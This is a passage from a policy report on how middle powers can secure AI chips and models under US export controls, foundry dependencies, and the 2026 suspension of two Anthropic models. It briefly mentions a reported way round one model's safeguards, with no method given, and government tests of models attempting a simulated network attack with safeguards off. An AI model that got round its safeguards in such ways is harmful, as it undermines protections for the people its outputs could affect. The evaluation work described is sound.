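The other main change affects data centres everywhere, including in close allies. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that since 2009 BIS had not treated renting out computing power as an export. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. That threshold is equivalent to only about 760 H100s, or roughly 1.1 MW.

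The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked sites, including when an operator takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, is exempt if the operator reports it. A state that hoped to cover the cost of a national data centre by renting spare capacity to Chinese companies would therefore need American permission.

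### From a design office in Seoul to a foundry in Taiwan

FuriosaAI, a South Korean company founded in 2017, designs accelerators for running AI models. It presented its second chip, RNGD, in 2024 and began receiving it in quantity in early 2026. TSMC makes the processor die on a 5 nm process. SK Hynix ships high-bandwidth memory from South Korea to Taiwan, where TSMC joins it to the processor. The finished part goes into cards and servers. The table shows where a company like this depends on others.

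| Stage | Usual supplier | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | American companies | The designer struggles to correct the chip or develop a successor |
| Licensed designs for standard parts of the chip | American and British companies | The designer has to replace and retest those parts |
| Processor dies | TSMC in Taiwan | Production stops until the designer adapts the chip to another foundry |
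| Memory | SK Hynix or Samsung in South Korea, or Micron | Processors wait for memory |
| Packaging | TSMC | Processors and memory wait until another company can join them |

The United States has already used the first of these dependencies. In May 2025 it told the main suppliers of chip design software to stop selling to China without an export licence, and lifted the restriction about six weeks later as part of a trade truce. A designer can usually keep working for a while with software it has already installed, but software licences expire, and a foundry's updated design rules may require newer versions.

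TSMC must also satisfy American rules before delivering a chip to a foreign designer. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that any logic chip of the 16/14 nm generation or better is a restricted accelerator. The presumption does not apply if BIS has approved the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. RNGD has about 40 billion, so it can avoid the presumption only if BIS has approved its designer.

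For now, designers from South Korea, Taiwan and most of Europe are automatically "authorised" if they give the foundry certain information, which it passes on to BIS. To stay authorised, they must also apply for approval by 31 December 2026, the deadline set in BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). Applicants then keep their status for 180 days, so a company that applied on the last day would need approval by the end of June 2027. Even if South Korea owned a chip's design and made its memory, the designer would still need to be on an American list.

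Designers in the five newly restricted countries have even fewer options. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the November rule no longer lets them rely on a foundry's or packaging company's transistor count, even for small chips. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia and splitting a large accelerator into smaller dies. But legitimate start-ups in Singapore also lose the option, and Samsung's foundry may lose their orders.

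RNGD, designed by South Korea's FuriosaAI, does about as many 8-bit operations per watt as Nvidia's H100, according to its published specifications, but it is far from the frontier. One Rubin module has the peak speed of about 33 RNGDs, so 100,000 RNGDs would match about 3,000 Rubins. Making those 100,000 chips would take about 2,300 wafers, assuming 0.1 defects per cm², and cost roughly $40 million before memory and packaging. FuriosaAI had raised about $250 million by mid-2025, less than 1% of the price of a leading-edge fab.

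South Korea could do more of the work at home. Samsung makes the newest accelerator from Rebellions, another South Korean designer, on its 4 nm process and also supplies the memory. A dispute with Taiwan would not stop an order like that, although Samsung's fabs depend on foreign machines and have to follow the same American rules.

European designers have fewer alternatives if a foreign chipmaker stops serving them. SiPearl, a French company founded in 2019, designed a general-purpose processor called Rhea1, partly for JUPITER. SiPearl licensed the processor cores from the British company Arm and sent the design to TSMC only in 2025, so JUPITER's Nvidia section was running before any Rhea1 chips existed. If TSMC stopped serving SiPearl, no fab in the EU could take over production on a comparable process, except perhaps Intel's in Ireland.

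### What still works after a cut-off

The table compares both routes with a domestic fab that uses foreign tools. The times for the fab come from the histories of Samsung and recent construction projects.

| | Imported accelerators | Home-designed, made abroad | Domestic fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $35 billion for a 1.1 GW site | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a first design, plus manufacture and a data centre | About $30 billion, plus designs, memory and a data centre |
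| Time to first use | One to three years, mostly for buildings and power | Five years or more | Three years to build; ten or more to reach the frontier |
| Performance | The best available | Usually a generation or more behind | Likely to be several generations behind at first |
| Installed chips after a cut-off | Keep working | Keep working | Keep working |
| New chips | None, unless another supplier steps in | None, until another foundry takes the order | Production continues for a time |
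| Software and repairs | May lose the maker's updates and parts | The designer can still update its own software | The same, if the designer is also domestic |

Imported chips, unlike EUV machines, do not need the manufacturer's engineers on site. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch. An operator cut off from Nvidia's software updates could keep using the last version it had installed, though it would miss later security fixes and might be unable to run new models efficiently. American officials might also allow maintenance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* describes June 2026 guidance that lets genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing restricted chips they already have, as long as they otherwise follow the rules. A future government could withdraw that guidance, and a company on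 the Entity List would face stricter treatment.

Obsolescence would do more damage than breakdowns. Suppose a state's cluster matches the world's largest single-site cluster when its supplies stop, and 5% of its remaining chips fail beyond repair each year. After three years, it would still have 86% of its original capacity. But if the capacity of the world's largest single-site cluster kept doubling every seven months, the state's cluster would have only about 2.4% of that capacity. If the doubling took a year, the figure would be 11%.

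This weakens the case for Brookings' proposal that middle powers jointly keep strategic inventories of accelerators. A state with 100,000 accelerators would need about 14,000 spares to cover three years of failures at that rate, and these would cost about $570 million. Chips in a warehouse lose value as quickly as those in use, so it would usually be better to install the extra chips at once and accept that capacity will shrink. It makes more sense to stock cheaper parts whose failure can stop a whole server, such as power supplies, pumps and network cables.

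A state that lost American chips could turn to Huawei, but Huawei cannot fill its Chinese orders, and the United States considers Huawei's Ascend chips likely to break American rules. Ordering a home-designed chip from a second foundry takes even longer, because each foundry has its own design rules. Even Huawei, which had its own designs, needed three years to recover from losing TSMC.

### The suspension of two models in June 2026

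Access to models can disappear faster than access to chips. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two newest models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

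The government gave no detailed reason in its letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials appeared worried about a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which someone used the method to find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them too. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent legal process.

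Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The government had let selected organisations return to Mythos 5 a week earlier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that, to have the controls lifted, Anthropic promised to search for security problems, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models.

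Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. A domestic data centre would not have helped them, because Anthropic ran the models and could switch them off. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that such controls can also affect companies' internal tools and automated agents that send requests to a restricted model. Software that a hospital or ministry bought from a local firm might therefore stop working.

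The November rule removed the general export category that BIS had created in January 2025 for AI model parameters. Because the June order went to one company by letter, this change probably does not prevent another order like it.

### Is it enough to control running models?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most states can control how they run and deploy models and what data they use, but cannot keep up with the companies that train the best models. They recommend that states run open-weight models as a hedge against losing access to proprietary ones, since anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and nobody can remotely switch off the downloaded copy.

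Middle powers can get the hardware for this. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. An RNGD has much less memory than a B300, so the model would need at least 30 RNGDs.

Serving a whole government takes more computing capacity, but it does not require a frontier data centre. If 500,000 officials each used 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in an eight-hour day, and one server handled 5,000 tokens a second, the government would need about 175 servers, with 1,400 accelerators drawing less than 3 MW. These inputs are guesses, but even if the real need were ten times greater, the United Kingdom or Germany could house the machines in one ordinary data centre.

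However, open-weight models are weaker than the best proprietary ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests by British and American government institutes in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so those results reflect the most the models could do. Still, a country that defended its networks with Kimi K3 could face attackers using a much better model.

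Woodward and Rogoyski add that most successful intrusions still exploit basic mistakes, such as unpatched software and default passwords. States can fix those without a frontier model, so losing access for a few weeks need not be a disaster. A permanent loss would be more serious because the gap would grow as attackers got newer models.

The hedge also depends on companies continuing to release their models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers could stop publishing them or the Chinese government could make them stop. Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models much better than relying on proprietary ones, but still a form of dependence. A middle power could train its own replacement, as South Korea has begun to do. Brookings reports that four South Korean models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable models, though they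 do not match the best American and Chinese ones.

A state that can run models under its own control can therefore keep public services and most businesses going after a cut-off. Where second-best performance is a serious disadvantage, as in cyber defence or competitive research, it would also have to bargain for guaranteed access to a frontier model or train one itself. A domestic fab would supply only part of what training requires. The state would also need researchers, around a gigawatt of accelerators, and a budget for costs that, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

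## Bargaining with suppliers and pooling with other states

A state that supplies something chipmakers cannot do without may be able to trade it for secure access to AI chips. The Netherlands has the most leverage of this kind because ASML is based there, yet it granted most US requests between 2022 and 2024. A few states pooling their money could afford a frontier data centre, but developing a rival to ASML's EUV scanner would probably take them well over a decade.

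### What makes a hold on supply strong

A government can promise early deliveries of a scarce part to countries that sell it accelerators, or hint that it will stop deliveries if they cut off its supply of accelerators. Both the offer and the threat work better if the part has few substitutes, buyers would need years to replace it, and the government would lose little by withholding it.

The damage from an embargo also depends on how much the buyer has in stock. If a fab has six months' supply of a chemical and can approve another supplier in nine months, it loses three months of production in an embargo. If the replacement takes five years, it loses four and a half years.

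The holder of a chokepoint loses sales by using it and has to expect retaliation. Dylan argues in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that the other side must stand to lose more than the holder, and that the holder must be able to withstand retaliation in other fields, such as finance or defence. Dylan formerly led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute and interviewed former American and Dutch officials.

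| Holder and input | Substitutes | Time to replace | Cost to the holder of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, lithography | None for EUV | A decade or more | Very high |
| Japan, photoresist | Few for the best resists | Probably several years | Low in lost sales, higher with retaliation |
| South Korea, high-bandwidth memory | Micron, for part of the supply | Two to four years for a new fab | High, but lower during a shortage |
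| Germany, EUV optics and lasers | None | A decade or more | High, and ASML suffers first |
| A state with none of these | Many other states have money, land and power | Months to a few years | Low |

The main weakness in the Dutch bargaining position is that stopping deliveries to American fabs would hurt ASML sooner than the fabs. ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and their light sources come from San Diego. If the Dutch government stopped the deliveries, the United States could block exports of the light sources, and ASML could not finish an EUV machine for any customer. The fabs could keep using the machines they already have, at least until those machines needed service. ASML would lose income immediately, and so would its suppliers, which it paid 16 billion euros in 2024.

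Photoresist is cheaper to withhold, because the world market is worth only a few billion dollars a year. It also spoils within months, so fabs cannot stockpile much. But Japan's experience with restricting it is discouraging. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require individual licences for sales of photoresist and two other chemicals to South Korea. South Korean fabs kept running, bought some resist from a plant in Belgium and helped local suppliers develop alternatives. By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, the South Korean companies depended on it a little less.

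South Korea's memory makers had about four-fifths of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market in 2025, or $28 billion of sales. Withholding that much HBM would normally be ruinous, but during the present shortage they could switch some of the same production lines to ordinary memory and still find buyers. Withholding HBM would also block sales of accelerators worth far more than the memory in them. At $15 per gigabyte, an Nvidia B300 accelerator contains about $4,300 of memory and sells for roughly $40,000.

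The United States could respond to a threat to cut off memory chips by withholding the yearly licences that Samsung and SK Hynix need for their fabs in China, so South Korea would be safer offering priority supply. Samsung and SK are among the buyers in Nvidia's South Korean agreements. Their importance as memory suppliers may have helped them secure those agreements, but the agreements alone do not prove it.

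Germany would find it hard to use its leverage alone. That leverage comes from ZEISS's mirrors and the lasers Trumpf makes for the EUV light source. Both companies supply ASML, so a German embargo would hit that Dutch company first. European Union law also generally forbids member states from restricting exports to each other. German optics would strengthen a joint European bargaining position more than Germany's own.

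A state that controls no hard-to-replace input has to offer things that others can also provide. The United Arab Emirates offered capital, energy and a useful location in return for Nvidia chips, but could not speed up the American licences. Indonesia or Spain could offer customers and sites for data centres, but would compete with many other countries.

Such a state could try to develop an indispensable product. Chatham House recommends concentrating investment on one or two areas of existing strength and screening foreign takeovers. It cites Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind as a strategic loss. Developing such a product is slow. ASML was founded in 1984, and the Dutch government paid for around half of its research in the early years.

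### American pressure on the Netherlands, 2022 to 2024

In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the United States could not simply impose export controls on the Netherlands, "because the Americans need us too". Two months later the Dutch government agreed to restrict exports of more precise immersion scanners. Former officials told Dylan that it would not have agreed so soon without American pressure.

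The Dutch did get something in return. The United States had restricted its own toolmakers first, in October 2022, which Alan Estevez, a senior American official, called a "down payment" to persuade allies. The Netherlands also gained time, because new Dutch licences let ASML keep shipping restricted scanners to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines there in October 2023 and 16 in November. If all 37 were immersion models at close to $90 million each, they brought in about $3.3 billion. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

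Dylan concludes that these gains mostly did not come from leverage. The United States would have restricted its own companies only if it expected the controls to slow Chinese chipmaking, and the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. When American officials discovered how many scanners ASML was shipping, they complained, and the Dutch government revoked licences. Throughout the talks, the United States could have used its foreign direct product rule, which one former official called a "pistol on the table".

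The former American officials said they held back to preserve alliances. Some also feared that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

Interviews after the event are imperfect evidence, and American officials have little reason to admit that an ally could have hurt them. But the outcome supports their account, because the Netherlands eventually restricted every type of scanner the United States had asked it to. The Netherlands had more influence over how the controls worked, and its government still issues its own licences. Interviewees credited this influence to a small group of Dutch experts who could argue the technical details, and to the personal attention of the prime minister, Mark Rutte.

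These talks tested whether the Netherlands could refuse an American demand about China. A request to buy accelerators might succeed more easily, because American companies want to sell them.

### The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would give allies a deadline to adopt American limits on chipmaking tools and would then let the United States impose them. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice over the bill by late June (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026).

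The dispute became much more public in November. The Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (full remarks in Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). In December, parliament and the cabinet both wrote to Congress. Parliament argued that the bill could damage the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

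France openly supported the Dutch. On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" at a press conference in Paris, and President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe should stand by a member state under economic pressure. Chen (2026) relays these remarks from Reuters in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article also cites the French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, who said that all EU instruments remained available but that France would not "react impulsively". The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

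One of those instruments is a 2023 law that lets the EU restrict trade with a country that uses economic pressure to change a member's policy. Using it would need the support of a qualified majority of member states, many of which have no large chip industry to defend and would risk American retaliation. French support therefore makes a European response more plausible but doesn't guarantee one.

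So far the campaign has not stopped the bill. On 8 December congressional leaders released the final text of the annual defence bill, which included the MATCH Act (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Dagblad010 had already judged that the measure had almost no chance of being defeated while it remained attached to defence spending (*Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML*, 2026). Sjoerdsma went to Washington anyway, and EenVandaag reported on 9 December that Jetten would join the talks the following week (*Ministers én premier Rob Jetten naar Amerika om 'ASML-wet' tegen te houden*, 2026).

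Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the final version of the bill was softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that China can now buy. On the public evidence, the Dutch deserve little credit for the softening, since a House committee had already softened the bill in April.

The Dutch may have more influence over what happens next. ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, Sebastian Reyn, told Dutch members of parliament that the Trump administration might not carry out the Match Act even if Congress passed it. He also pointed out that the act calls for talks with partners, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026). The White House had opposed the act in the summer, so it might welcome a compromise with the Dutch.

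Reports of the campaign mention letters, visits and European support, but no Dutch threat to withhold scanners from American chipmakers. That fits the earlier interviews. Such a threat would endanger all of ASML's business to protect its sales in China.

### A scanner built by four states

If one state has too little leverage, several could combine theirs or try to replace the supplier they all depend on. The table compares three proposals.

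| Proposal | Cost | Time | Rules on technology | Main reason to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint EUV scanner | Probably tens of billions of dollars | Well over a decade | Each member's controls, plus American ones | Members can buy from ASML |
| Shared data centre | About $35 billion for a gigawatt | One to three years | American rules on the chips | A member gets a better offer alone |
| Alignment with the United States | Investments and policy concessions | Months to years | American conditions | The United States changes its terms |

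ORF Middle East, part of India's Observer Research Foundation, proposes that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India build a competitor to ASML's EUV machine. Japan would supply materials such as photoresist, and South Korea would test the machine in its fabs. The Emirates would provide money and data centres that need the chips, and Indian engineers would work on the design.

The plan has no budget. Dylan cites estimates that EUV originally cost tens of billions of dollars to develop. If the four states spent $30 billion and then bought 100 machines, development alone would add $300 million to the cost of each, more than ASML charges for a standard EUV machine. The Emirates could lend the money, but someone would still have to persuade Samsung and SK Hynix to use a costlier and less reliable machine.

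ORF Middle East describes a decade-long programme, which would be faster than ASML managed. AI Futures Project expects China to need more than a decade, even with a prototype. The four states would also need mirrors as good as those from ZEISS. Japan is best placed to make them, because Nikon built an experimental EUV scanner in the 2000s before giving up.

Sharing the technology would be difficult even among friendly countries. ORF Middle East refers to "shared IP terms" but does not set them out. South Korea can imprison people who take its most strategic technologies abroad. A Japanese company would want to know who could use its lens designs if the partnership ended. American parts or software in the scanner would also make it subject to American rules.

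Each member would also have a reason to leave. South Korea and Japan can already buy ASML's machines, and the Emirates would risk their supply of Nvidia chips if the United States objected. ASML is looking for partners in India. ORF Middle East takes this as a sign that India is ready for the project, but it also gives India a reason to work with ASML instead. If the United States disliked the plan, it could break up the group by making one member a good offer.

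A more modest option is for states to cooperate on chemicals, masks and protective films, which the same article calls the most realistic entry points for middle powers. They could do this without first replacing ASML.

### Shared data centres

Regional computing is easier for middle powers to afford. Chatham House suggests that Gulf states could use their cheap energy for shared data centres and that Nordic countries could use their cool climate. A one-gigawatt site would cost about 2% of the five Nordic countries' combined annual output, which they could spread over several years. Partner countries could also order chips together and ask for better terms than any would get alone.

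States that pool their computing capacity would still depend on foreign chips, though they would share the burden. They would have to choose the host country carefully, because accelerators for a site in Saudi Arabia or the Emirates currently need an American licence, while those for a site in Norway do not.

Members would also have to trust the host, which controls the electricity and could give its own users priority in a crisis. EuroHPC, the EU body that owns JUPITER, divides computing time broadly according to who paid for the machine. A frontier data centre would need firmer rules, because a single training run could occupy most of it for months. Two smaller sites in different countries would give each member some protection, but the connections between the chips would be slower.

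Some groups of states will find cooperation harder than others. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have each made separate agreements with the United States and compete to become the region's AI centre. Chatham House expects small groups to coordinate more easily than the EU, and compares larger joint projects to Airbus, the aircraft maker that European states created together. Airbus is an encouraging example, but it took 33 years to deliver more aircraft than Boeing.

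### Alignment with one great power

A state can also decide to depend on the United States or China and bargain over the terms. Chatham House calls this alignment and uses the Emirates as its main example. The Emirates gave up on full independence and got early access to American models and data centres. This is the quickest of the three options for a state that mainly wants the best chips soon.

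*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a much closer form of pooling, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models in one joint project with companies. Allies would join partly to get access to the chips. A middle power might gain more say over frontier AI this way than by running a weaker cluster at home. How much say it had would depend on its voting rights and on whether it could take a copy of the model if it left.

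Aligning with a stronger country is risky because that country can change its policy, as the United States did with its chip export rules and its order about Anthropic's models. Chatham House recommends written agreements on when access can stop, along with enough local expertise to switch suppliers. Such an agreement would make a sudden cut-off more embarrassing for the United States, but a court in Abu Dhabi, for example, could not force Nvidia to deliver chips.

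Japan buys American chips and cloud services while paying for its own language models, which Chatham House calls hedging. Hedging requires staff who can make different suppliers' systems work together, and using both Chinese and American products can make both governments suspicious. Hedging also cannot provide a second source of frontier accelerators while Huawei is unable to meet demand in China.

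### Chip supply and international limits on AI

Some proposals for controlling dangerous AI depend on the same concentrated supply chain that middle powers want to escape. Under Belfield's proposal, each country would regulate its own frontier AI developers, and an international agency would verify that the country was doing so. Countries without an approved system could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield compares this to nuclear controls and finds the chip industry more concentrated than the nuclear industry. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods on the main nuclear export-control list, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

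New producers would weaken such an agreement. A country that broke the rules could buy from a supplier outside the agreement, and inspectors would find it harder to count the world's chips. More suppliers would also make it more likely that at least one fails to enforce the rules. If each has a 95% chance of enforcing them in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do so is 86% with three suppliers and 60% with ten.

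Even a small fab could matter. A national plant that made 100,000 accelerators like Huawei's Ascend 950 would be far behind the frontier. But Belfield uses 10²⁶ operations as the size of training run that should receive extra scrutiny, and expects governments to raise this threshold over time. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, the time needed would be

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 3.3 million seconds

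or about 39 days. The plant's owner could therefore train a model that the 2024 threshold covers without buying a single foreign accelerator.

An agreement could still restrain a fab that uses foreign tools, because the toolmakers' governments could cut off parts and servicing. The fab would probably also need imported memory. A country that made its own tools would be much harder to restrain. For the foreseeable future, China is the only country likely to do so, and an agreement would therefore need its participation whether or not any middle power builds a fab.

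More chip-producing states could arguably help a supply-based agreement. A state that imports all its chips may see such an agreement as a way for others to keep control, and may fear that they will cut it off over an unrelated quarrel. A state with some production of its own would risk less by joining, would have something to offer in the negotiations, and might want rules that bind its competitors.

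Nuclear history gives this argument some support. France was a nuclear exporter that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet in the 1970s it helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group and set rules for sales with the other suppliers. The same period also shows the risk of technology leaking. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the uranium enrichment company jointly set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Pakistan used the designs in its weapons programme, and Khan's network later sold the technology to other countries.

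The Dutch record on chip tools is similarly mixed. The Netherlands accepted controls it had helped negotiate and is resisting ones that the United States would impose, which suggests that suppliers cooperate more readily when they help negotiate the terms. But ASML sold China as many scanners as its licences allowed before the controls took full effect. New chip producers would have the same commercial interest in delaying controls.

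An agreement could deal with some of this by making inspections and a register of chips a condition of buying advanced chipmaking tools. A government planning its first fab would have good reason to accept, since it could not start production without the tools, but it would have less reason once it could build them itself.
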